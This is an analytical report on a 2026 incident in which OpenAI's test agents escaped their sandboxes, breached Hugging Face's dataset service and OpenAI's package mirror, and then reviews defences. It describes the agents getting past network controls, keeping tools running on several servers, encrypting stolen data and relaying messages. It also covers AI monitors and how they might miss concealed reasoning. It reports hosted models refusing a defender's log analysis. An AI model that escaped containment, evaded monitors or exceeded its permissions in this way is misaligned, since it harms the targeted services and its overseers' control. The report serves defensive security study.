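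Publicly exposed credentials are a less consistent risk. OpenAI reports that its agents found exposed credentials belonging to users of Hugging Face and several other services, and that they attacked Hugging Face and one other service. At Hugging Face, the exposed credentials were little more useful than a new account. The mirror's signing key, which agents had left where every sandbox at OpenAI could read it, did far more damage. Horatau points out that OpenAI's cleanup missed the key.

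### Was any of this new?

Hugging Face and OpenAI emphasize different aspects of the July attack. Hugging Face calls the individual weaknesses "familiar" and says a capable human could have found them. It thinks the agents differed from a human attacker in how many paths they could try and how quickly they replaced the ones that failed. OpenAI puts more weight on autonomy and warns in its report that attackers may adopt "autonomous offensive agent collectives".

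Many security specialists think the failure was more ordinary. Horatau argues that most of what OpenAI presents as the model's capability came from the model combined with a badly designed environment. In *Agentic containment escapes*, Kennedy (2026) blames the test setup. The security company Sophos writes, "Cybersecurity fundamentals still decide the outcome."

The evidence largely supports Hugging Face's account of the weaknesses, which were mostly of familiar types. Wiz had warned about access to cloud credentials two years earlier, Python's documentation has warned about pickle for far longer, and JFrog had already fixed similar mistakes in Artifactory. But nobody had reported the particular Artifactory flaws that the agents used, even though many companies depend on the program.

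The record of failures also supports Hugging Face's emphasis on volume. According to Fortune, the company said that most of the roughly 17,600 actions failed. A human attacker might give up after a few hundred failures, but hundreds of agents can keep going. If each attempt had a 1 in 1,000 chance and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 3,000 attempts would be about 95%:

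1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

A high failure rate is therefore little comfort to a defender if failing costs the attacker almost nothing.

Speed seems to have mattered less than volume at first. A skilled human team might also have gone from reading a worker's secrets to running a command on a worker within half a day. Speed mattered more once the agents were inside and had to keep rebuilding their access. 凤凰网科技 reports that they kept copies of their tools running on 11 servers, so shutting one down didn't stop the others.

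Hugging Face may have avoided damage to its cloud resources because the agents weren't trying to cause any, rather than because its defenses stopped them. According to 凤凰网科技, the agents only simulated the cloud commands that could have deleted or changed resources. Hugging Face credits its existing safeguards with stopping an attempt to alter its build scripts. If that attempt was the change to a private repository that set off an automatic test, the safeguards kept the change out of the finished software but didn't prevent the agents' code from running.

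The claim that the agents acted autonomously is the hardest of these to dismiss. Nobody asked them to attack Hugging Face, chose their targets or directed their steps. SANS ISC, a security monitoring group, wrote soon after the disclosure that "The techniques were mundane; the autonomy was not." It also advised readers to treat OpenAI's account as marketing until someone independent had corroborated it. Wijk and colleagues have since corroborated much of it by reading the agents' records.

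But people made the autonomy dangerous. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent, turned off safeguards, given it hacking tasks and allowed a test to continue after staff saw agents communicating. The agents might have acted very differently with other instructions or on tasks they could solve.

Good evidence also supports the argument for basic security. The agents needed only the shared credential to create their first message board, without exploiting any flaw. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* reports that Claude models that broke into three organizations during misconfigured tests used methods as simple as guessing weak passwords.

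Basic security measures weren't always enough, though, because they protect against known flaws and an attacker can keep finding unknown ones. OpenAI's repairs to its mirror in early July included several of the steps a competent security team would take first, but an agent was back on the internet within two days.

It is reasonable to assume that agents using the best models without safeguards will find some way into a system if it has many flaws and they can keep trying. Willison goes too far in concluding that such models "will find an exploit if there is one to be found." The agents are known to have used only a handful of the 43 Artifactory flaws, and nobody knows how many others they looked for and missed.

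It is also uncertain how cheap it has become to find a route through several weaknesses. Delinea argues that the agents succeeded because this now costs so little. But JFrog says the full chain of events took 3 million GPU hours (a GPU is the type of processor that runs AI models), which would cost about $6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The figure may include a lot of ordinary test work, and a second attacker who knew the route would need much less. Still, it doesn't support the idea that just anyone could have afforded the original search.

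### What outsiders cannot know

No AI lab publishes an inventory of the systems that automatically open outside files. An outsider can sometimes detect a server on the public internet, as Oligo did, but can't see a mirror, tracker or scheduler on a private network. The public knows how OpenAI's mirror worked mainly because agents broke into it.

Published flaws are a poor substitute for such an inventory. Artifactory's 43 advisories show that people examined it closely and that JFrog published what they found. A rival product with no advisories could be safer, or nobody may have examined it. Comparing hubs or labs by their published flaws has the same problem.

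Companies also have wide discretion over what they disclose. OpenAI voluntarily adopted a policy for reporting flaws it finds in other people's software. The policy helped JFrog release its fixes, but it doesn't require OpenAI to publish weaknesses in its own network. OpenAI staff saw the agents' message board on 26 May, but the company didn't describe it publicly until August.

More incidents came to light in the following months. According to Kennedy, OpenAI's agents gained access to unpublished information on an Australian Medicare statistics site, used a German software wiki as a message board, and uploaded malicious packages to RubyGems, the public registry for Ruby. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that agents had uploaded 53 user-supplied images to outside hosting sites. None of this was in Hugging Face's original disclosure, and most of it happened on systems that Hugging Face couldn't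 see.

Even a company that investigates its own servers can underestimate the damage at first. 凤凰网科技 reports that Hugging Face's automatic analysis initially found only about a quarter of the leaked data, and that investigators found the rest after working out how the agents had encrypted it. If a company says it has "no evidence" of further theft, the reliability of that claim therefore depends on how well its logs and tools could have detected the theft. Dubach similarly notes that data may have left a network without appearing in the logs that investigators reviewed.

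The published reports also leave out material that would help outsiders judge them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report contains almost none of the models' written reasoning and none of the employees' reasoning. Without the employees' reasoning, outsiders can't easily tell whether staff let the June test continue because they lacked information, misjudged the danger or were under pressure to finish.

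Silence from other labs is weak evidence that they have avoided similar problems, because a lab that hasn't searched for incidents may not know what its agents have done. According to Delinea, Anthropic found the three break-ins by Claude models through a search prompted by the Hugging Face attack. Meta and Google also disclosed cases in which models had internet access by mistake.

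## Which defences would have stopped these attacks?

No single defence would have stopped every attack on model hubs and AI labs since 2024. Safer file formats keep a model's weights from running code on the computer that loads them, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 attacked with datasets instead. Isolating the workers that process uploads would have done more against them. If a worker has no credentials, no open network connection and only one file to process, an attacker who takes it over has little to steal and no way to reach other systems.

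### A format with nothing to run

Hugging Face designed safetensors to replace pickle for model weights. According to *safetensors*, the software's documentation page on docs.rs, the first eight bytes of a file give the length of the JSON description that follows. This description lists each table of numbers with its name, number type, shape and position. The rest of the file contains the numbers.

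Suppose a very small model consists of one table, named "table", with two rows and three columns of 32-bit numbers. Each number takes four bytes, so the table takes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 bytes.

| Part of the file | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 8 bytes | The number 64 |
| Description | 64 bytes | 61 characters giving the name, the number type, the shape (2 × 3) and the position (bytes 0 to 24), then three spaces of padding |
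| Numbers | 24 bytes | Six numbers, one after another |

The file takes 96 bytes, and a loader can check it before using any of it. The shape requires 24 bytes, the description lists 24, and 24 remain after the description. If these figures disagree, the loader rejects the file. The format has no way to name a function, so a file can't make the loader call one. According to PyTorch's *Safetensors*, the loader also rejects any description longer than 100 megabytes, because a hostile file could otherwise use up the machine's memory.

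Hugging Face, the research group EleutherAI and the image-model company Stability AI paid for an outside audit of safetensors before making it their default format, according to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*. The auditor, Trail of Bits, reported ten findings in March 2023. It rated none as high severity, three as medium, three as low and three as informational, and left one undetermined. Nine of the ten concerned missing or weak checks on data.

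The 2023 audit found that the software didn't compare the description carefully enough with the amount of data, so someone could add extra data to a valid file. Such a file might also be valid in another format, and two programs could then treat it as different types of file. The developers now require the description to account for every byte. The audit doesn't cover later versions of the software, but a format this simple has few places where a serious flaw could occur.

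Safetensors protects only the weights, but a repository can also include settings, a chat template and program files. The fake Qwen2 models of autumn 2026 ran their code before any weights loaded, so the format of the weights made no difference.

Loading libraries usually require permission before running such code, but the check can fail. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reported three flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models. The flaws let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it, despite the safeguard. Less than two months earlier, *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) had reported another flaw that let malicious models run code.

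### Loaders that refuse most functions

Pickle becomes much safer if the loading program refuses to call most functions. PyTorch has had a restricted loading mode since 2022. The loader still reads the pickle instructions, but it checks each function or class named in the file against a short list of those that ordinary weights need. If a name isn't on the list, loading stops with an error. Users can add names for models they trust.

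Users had to turn this mode on themselves until January 2025, when PyTorch 2.6 made it the default. The change protects people who never think about the setting.

In April 2025 PyTorch's developers disclosed a flaw that let a hostile file run code even in the restricted mode. It affected version 2.5.1 and earlier, so people who had turned the mode on in those versions were less safe than they thought. Version 2.6 already contained the fix, along with the new default.

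The restriction also blocks some legitimate models. In the PickleBall study, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of 16,661 popular repositories, and 15% of those wouldn't load under a restrictive policy. That is about 1,100 repositories:

16,661 × 0.449 × 0.15 ≈ 1,122

To use one of these models, a user has to extend the list or turn the protection off. An attacker can therefore publish a model that fails to load and tell users to turn the protection off.

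Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall, which replaces the single list with one for each library. It analyzes a library's source code to work out which functions and classes legitimate models from that library need, and allows only those during loading. In their tests, it rejected every malicious model and loaded 79.8% of the legitimate ones. The best existing restricted loader accepted 22% fewer legitimate models.

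PickleBall would still reject one legitimate model in five, which is a lot for a hub but may be acceptable to a company that uses a few dozen models. It blocked every malicious model in the test, but the test covered only attacks that the researchers already had. An attacker who knows the list of allowed functions could try to do harm using only those, though this is much harder than being free to call any function.

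### Taking the feature away

A developer can also remove a dangerous feature. Hugging Face's datasets library used to run the loading scripts that came with some datasets. In 2024 it began to require the user's permission, and version 4.0, released in July 2025, stopped supporting the scripts. Malicious scripts like the nine that Zhao and colleagues found can no longer run this way, even with the user's permission.

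Only 3.7% of the datasets in the same search had a loading script. Their owners had to convert the data to a standard format such as Parquet or ask users to stay on an old version of the library.

Removing scripts a year before the break-in didn't prevent it, because the agents used a loader that took its instructions from a configuration. Dataset authors still needed a way to describe unusual files, and the configuration gave them one, but it supported a full template language when filling in numbered file names requires only counting. Hugging Face has since stopped evaluating templates in its dataset software, according to ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026).

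### What scanners can and can't find

A pickle scanner reads a file's instructions without running them. 8kSec, a security company, describes two widely used tools. Picklescan, which Hugging Face runs on uploads, flags the names of dangerous functions, such as those that start other programs. Fickling, made by Trail of Bits, translates the instructions into ordinary Python so that a person can read what the file would do.

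Other scanners cover more formats. The documentation of Promptfoo, a company that makes testing tools for AI applications, describes a scanner that checks the structure of GGUF model files and searches their descriptive text for suspicious content and references that lead outside the expected folder. The scanner also looks for hidden pickle data and programs in ExecuTorch files, which package PyTorch models for phones and other small devices.

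Scanners flag safe models and miss malicious ones. JFrog judged more than 96% of Hugging Face's "unsafe" pickle warnings to be false, and Kellas and colleagues found that the scanners they tested missed models already known to be malicious. Attackers and researchers have evaded scanners many times.

A scanner's mistakes do more harm than a restricted loader's. A scanner lets through any attack its developers didn't anticipate, whereas a restricted loader accepts only what it recognizes as ordinary weights, so an unfamiliar file produces an error message and the user loses some time. For this reason, a hub shouldn't rely on a scan to decide which files are safe to load with full permissions. Scans are more useful for finding known malware already on the hub and for tracing related uploads after someone reports a malicious one.

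A pickle scanner would not have stopped the July datasets, because they contained nothing for it to detect. Another scanner could have searched the data files for references to the worker's own storage, as Promptfoo's scanner does for GGUF files, but someone would first have had to realize that such references were dangerous. A developer who knows this can make the software that reads the files refuse them.

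### What a signature proves

To sign a model, a publisher computes a fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if even one byte changes. The publisher then signs the list of fingerprints with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key approved exactly these files. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of its tool for signing models in April 2025.

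Model signing would help people who know whose signature to expect. The attackers behind the fake OpenAI model of May 2026 could copy the real model's description but not forge OpenAI's signature. However, the victims followed the page's instructions to run a program, and people who do that may not check signatures.

A signature doesn't prove that a file is harmless or that its publisher still controls the key. In March 2026 attackers released malicious versions of LiteLLM using a maintainer's publishing credentials. If the build system that leaked those credentials had also been able to sign releases, the malicious versions would have had valid signatures. A signature on a stranger's dataset would show only that the stranger uploaded it.

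Fingerprints are useful even without signatures. In July the agents stored a false container image under a trusted name in OpenAI's mirror. A machine that requested the image by fingerprint instead of by name would have rejected the false copy. After the break-in, Hugging Face checked the fingerprints of its published container images and packages, and noze reports that they matched the expected values. That is better evidence that nobody had altered them than a lack of suspicious log entries would be.

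### A worker with nothing to steal

Flaws in the software that opens files will keep appearing, so a hub also needs to limit the damage when an attacker exploits one. Horatau compares this with web browsers, whose makers assume that a hostile page will eventually break out of its sandbox, so they build further barriers behind the sandbox.

For a dataset preview, a separate program could start a new virtual machine and copy one dataset into it. A virtual machine has its own operating system, whereas a container shares the core of the host's. The worker inside the virtual machine has no credentials and can't connect to the internet or to other internal servers. It reads the dataset and writes the first rows to one fixed location. Another program, which never opens the original file, checks that the result is a plain table of text and numbers and then publishes it. The hub destroys the virtual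 machine when the job ends.

The July attacks would have achieved little against this design. The worker would have held no secrets for the data file to point to, and the template that ran commands would have run them on a machine with no network connection. An attacker who read too far into memory would have seen only parts of the same dataset. Any changes to the machine would have disappeared with it.

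Conversion is harder to isolate than previewing because its result has to go back onto the hub, which requires write permission. In HiddenLayer's 2024 study, the program that loaded the hostile model also had that permission. If a separate program publishes the result, hostile code can corrupt only the converted copy of the dataset that contained it.

Starting a new virtual machine for every job takes time and money, though the delay can be short. Amazon says its Firecracker software can start a small one in about 125 milliseconds. Jobs that need graphics processors are harder to separate, because several often share one expensive machine. A determined attacker might still escape a virtual machine, but would first need to find another flaw, in the virtual machine itself.

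In July, Hugging Face's dataset service already let datasets load data only from a list of web addresses. Elastic reports that this restriction blocked the agents' early attempts to reach the cloud's metadata service. The agents then turned to files on the worker itself, which the restriction didn't cover.

### What Hugging Face changed

Hugging Face closed both routes into the dataset service, blocked pods from the cloud's metadata service, gave each cluster its own credentials, and tightened the rules on what may start in its clusters. According to ZenML's list of repairs, it also replaced passwords and keys, even for clusters the agents hadn't directly accessed.

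Many programs there now use workload identity instead of a stored key. Each program proves where it is running and receives a credential that soon expires. Tailscale, which makes Hugging Face's private network software, says this method could have reduced the risk from the network key that the agents stole. According to noze, that key let them reach 181 devices. An attacker who controls a program can still request new credentials, but these expire soon after the defenders regain control.

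SANS, a security training institute, reports that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. The agents had left pieces of benchmark code on its machines, and investigators couldn't tell these pieces from rootkits (programs that hide an intruder's presence), so rebuilding was safer than judging each one.

These changes would have made the July attack much harder, because blocking the metadata service and giving each cluster separate credentials would have removed two of the agents' main ways of spreading from one worker. But ZenML's list doesn't include processing each dataset on a disposable machine or keeping credentials off the workers. If Hugging Face hasn't made those two changes, the next flaw in a file reader could again expose whatever the worker can read.

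Beyond its list of repairs, Hugging Face recommends strict isolation around tests of AI models, short-lived credentials and monitoring that can quickly connect events across systems, according to the extracts skybrian reproduces in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's sandboxes had several barriers in July, but an agent could bypass them through one permitted service. On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine that contained their sandbox. One of them tried to reach the internet, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The agent then went through the package mirror, which the controls allowed it to use.

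OpenAI has since removed the mirror from the system that runs these sandboxes. High-risk code now has to run in virtual-machine sandboxes. The sandbox and the cluster have independent network controls, which a program inside the sandbox can't change. The company is also adding decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them, and is using its own models to search for weaknesses.

The high-risk sandboxes may still use a service that supplies stored copies of web pages, and other research programs can get permission to fetch live pages through it. On 26 May, agents used that service to write to Hugging Face and set up a relay there. OpenAI has tightened the controls on it, but it could become the next weak point, as could any service that many sandboxes can reach.

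Removing credentials wasn't enough on its own. OpenAI stopped giving new sandboxes the shared credential in early July, but by 9 July the rebuilt mirror had issued agents year-long access tokens without requiring a login.

OpenAI now also uses AI monitors to read models' reasoning in more of its training runs and tests. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. On 27 June, by contrast, staff understood much of what the agents were doing and let the test continue.

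An hour would have been too slow to prevent the first disclosure at Hugging Face, which came three minutes after the upload, but fast enough to stop the agents well before they gained administrator-level access. OpenAI says the new monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, which is plausible because the agents wrote openly about their plans. But OpenAI expanded the monitors after studying this incident, so detecting it is a fairly easy test for them. A model that kept its plans out of its written reasoning would be harder to detect.

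OpenAI also tested its "auto-review" system, in which another model reviews actions that need extra permissions and can block them. In preliminary experiments, the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked. Customers of OpenAI's coding agent could already use it, but the July agents ran without it.

The new controls didn't end the problem. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, reports that the company paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. The model had got past a network restriction two months after OpenAI began rebuilding them, though the company noticed and stopped its work, which is an improvement on June. Frontier training now runs with no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within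 35 seconds of an order to halt.

### AI on the defenders' side

According to ZenML, Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring detected the July attack but didn't rate the threat highly enough to call the staff on duty, so the company lost time. noze says instead that the system never connected the signals during the attack. ZenML's version fits better with Hugging Face's first disclosure, which attributes the detection to connecting the signals. In both accounts, the system had the evidence but didn't get a person to act on it soon enough.

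According to SANS, many of the agents' early probes looked minor, and each fell below the level that would have raised an alarm. SANS recommends planting false credentials and servers. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use them, so a single attempt is strong evidence of an intruder. Elastic recommends watching for certain outcomes, whatever tool causes them. For example, a dataset worker has little reason to open a command line or collect passwords, so either action should trigger an alert even if the worker is an approved program.

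After the attack, Hugging Face used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, which it says took hours instead of days. The company first tried commercial models, which refused because the log was full of real attack commands. Fortune (2026) reported that the company didn't name the model it had tried. Drawing on the later timeline, noze identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

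Hugging Face then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own servers, which also meant it didn't have to send the stolen credentials in the log to anyone else. The refusals came during the investigation, so they can't have helped the agents get in, but they would have mattered more if responders had needed the answers to stop an attack in progress.

Hosted models should still keep these safeguards. A page of attack commands doesn't show whether the sender is investigating a break-in or planning one. If a model helped everyone who claimed to be a defender, attackers would make the same claim. Hugging Face itself wrote, "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models."

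A provider can instead verify security teams before an emergency and give them a less restricted model, as Anthropic does for the organizations it invites to use Mythos 5. SANS thinks this isn't an adequate fallback and advises security teams to choose an open-weight model and practice with it in advance. (Rob T. Lee, who wrote the SANS article, is also an author of the study it recommends.) The two approaches work well together, because verified access gives defenders the strongest models, and a local model keeps working if the provider refuses and can be used without sending stolen credentials outside the company.

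### Defenses against the reported cases

In the table below, "prevented" means the attack would have failed in the form it took, "limited" means it would have done less damage or reached fewer people, and "no effect" means it would have gone much the same way. Each rating is a judgment that assumes the defence was in use and working.

| Defense | Fake Qwen2 model, March 2026 | Fake Qwen2 models, autumn 2026 | Hugging Face's dataset workers, July 2026 | OpenAI's package mirror, July 2026 |
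|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting only safetensors weights | Prevented: the file couldn't have called a function | No effect: the code was in a program file | No effect: the agents uploaded datasets | No effect: the agents used packages and container images |
| Restricted loading of pickle files | Prevented: the loader would have refused the call | No effect: the code ran before the weights loaded | No effect: neither flaw involved pickle | No effect: it doesn't cover Ruby packages or images |
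| Refusing remote code | No effect: pickle needs no separate program file | Prevented: the code needed the operator's permission | No effect: the agents used a data file and a configuration | No effect: the mirror's own software was at fault |
| The hub's existing scanners | No effect: none had raised a warning | No effect: none flagged the most popular copy | No effect: they weren't looking for these flaws | No effect: they don't inspect a lab's private mirror |
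| Signatures and fingerprints | Limited: a careful user would have missed Alibaba's signature | Limited: the same check would have exposed the copies | No effect: any user may publish a dataset | Limited: they would have exposed the false image, but not stopped the takeover |
| Disposable machines without credentials or open network access | Limited: the code would have run but couldn't have connected to the attacker | Limited: the miner couldn't have sent its work to the attacker | Limited: the agents' code would have run with nothing to steal | Limited: separate mirrors would have kept the agents apart, but a mirror needs internet access |
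| Narrow, short-lived credentials | Limited: the attacker would have found less to steal | Limited: mining needs no credentials, but some versions also gave remote access | Limited: the agents would have had fewer ways to spread | Limited: the agents also found ways in without the shared credential |
| Fast alerts that reach a person | Limited: a user could have cut the connection | Limited: an operator could have stopped the mining early | Limited: staff could have acted before the agents reached the clusters | Limited: an alert came on 27 June, but staff let the test continue |
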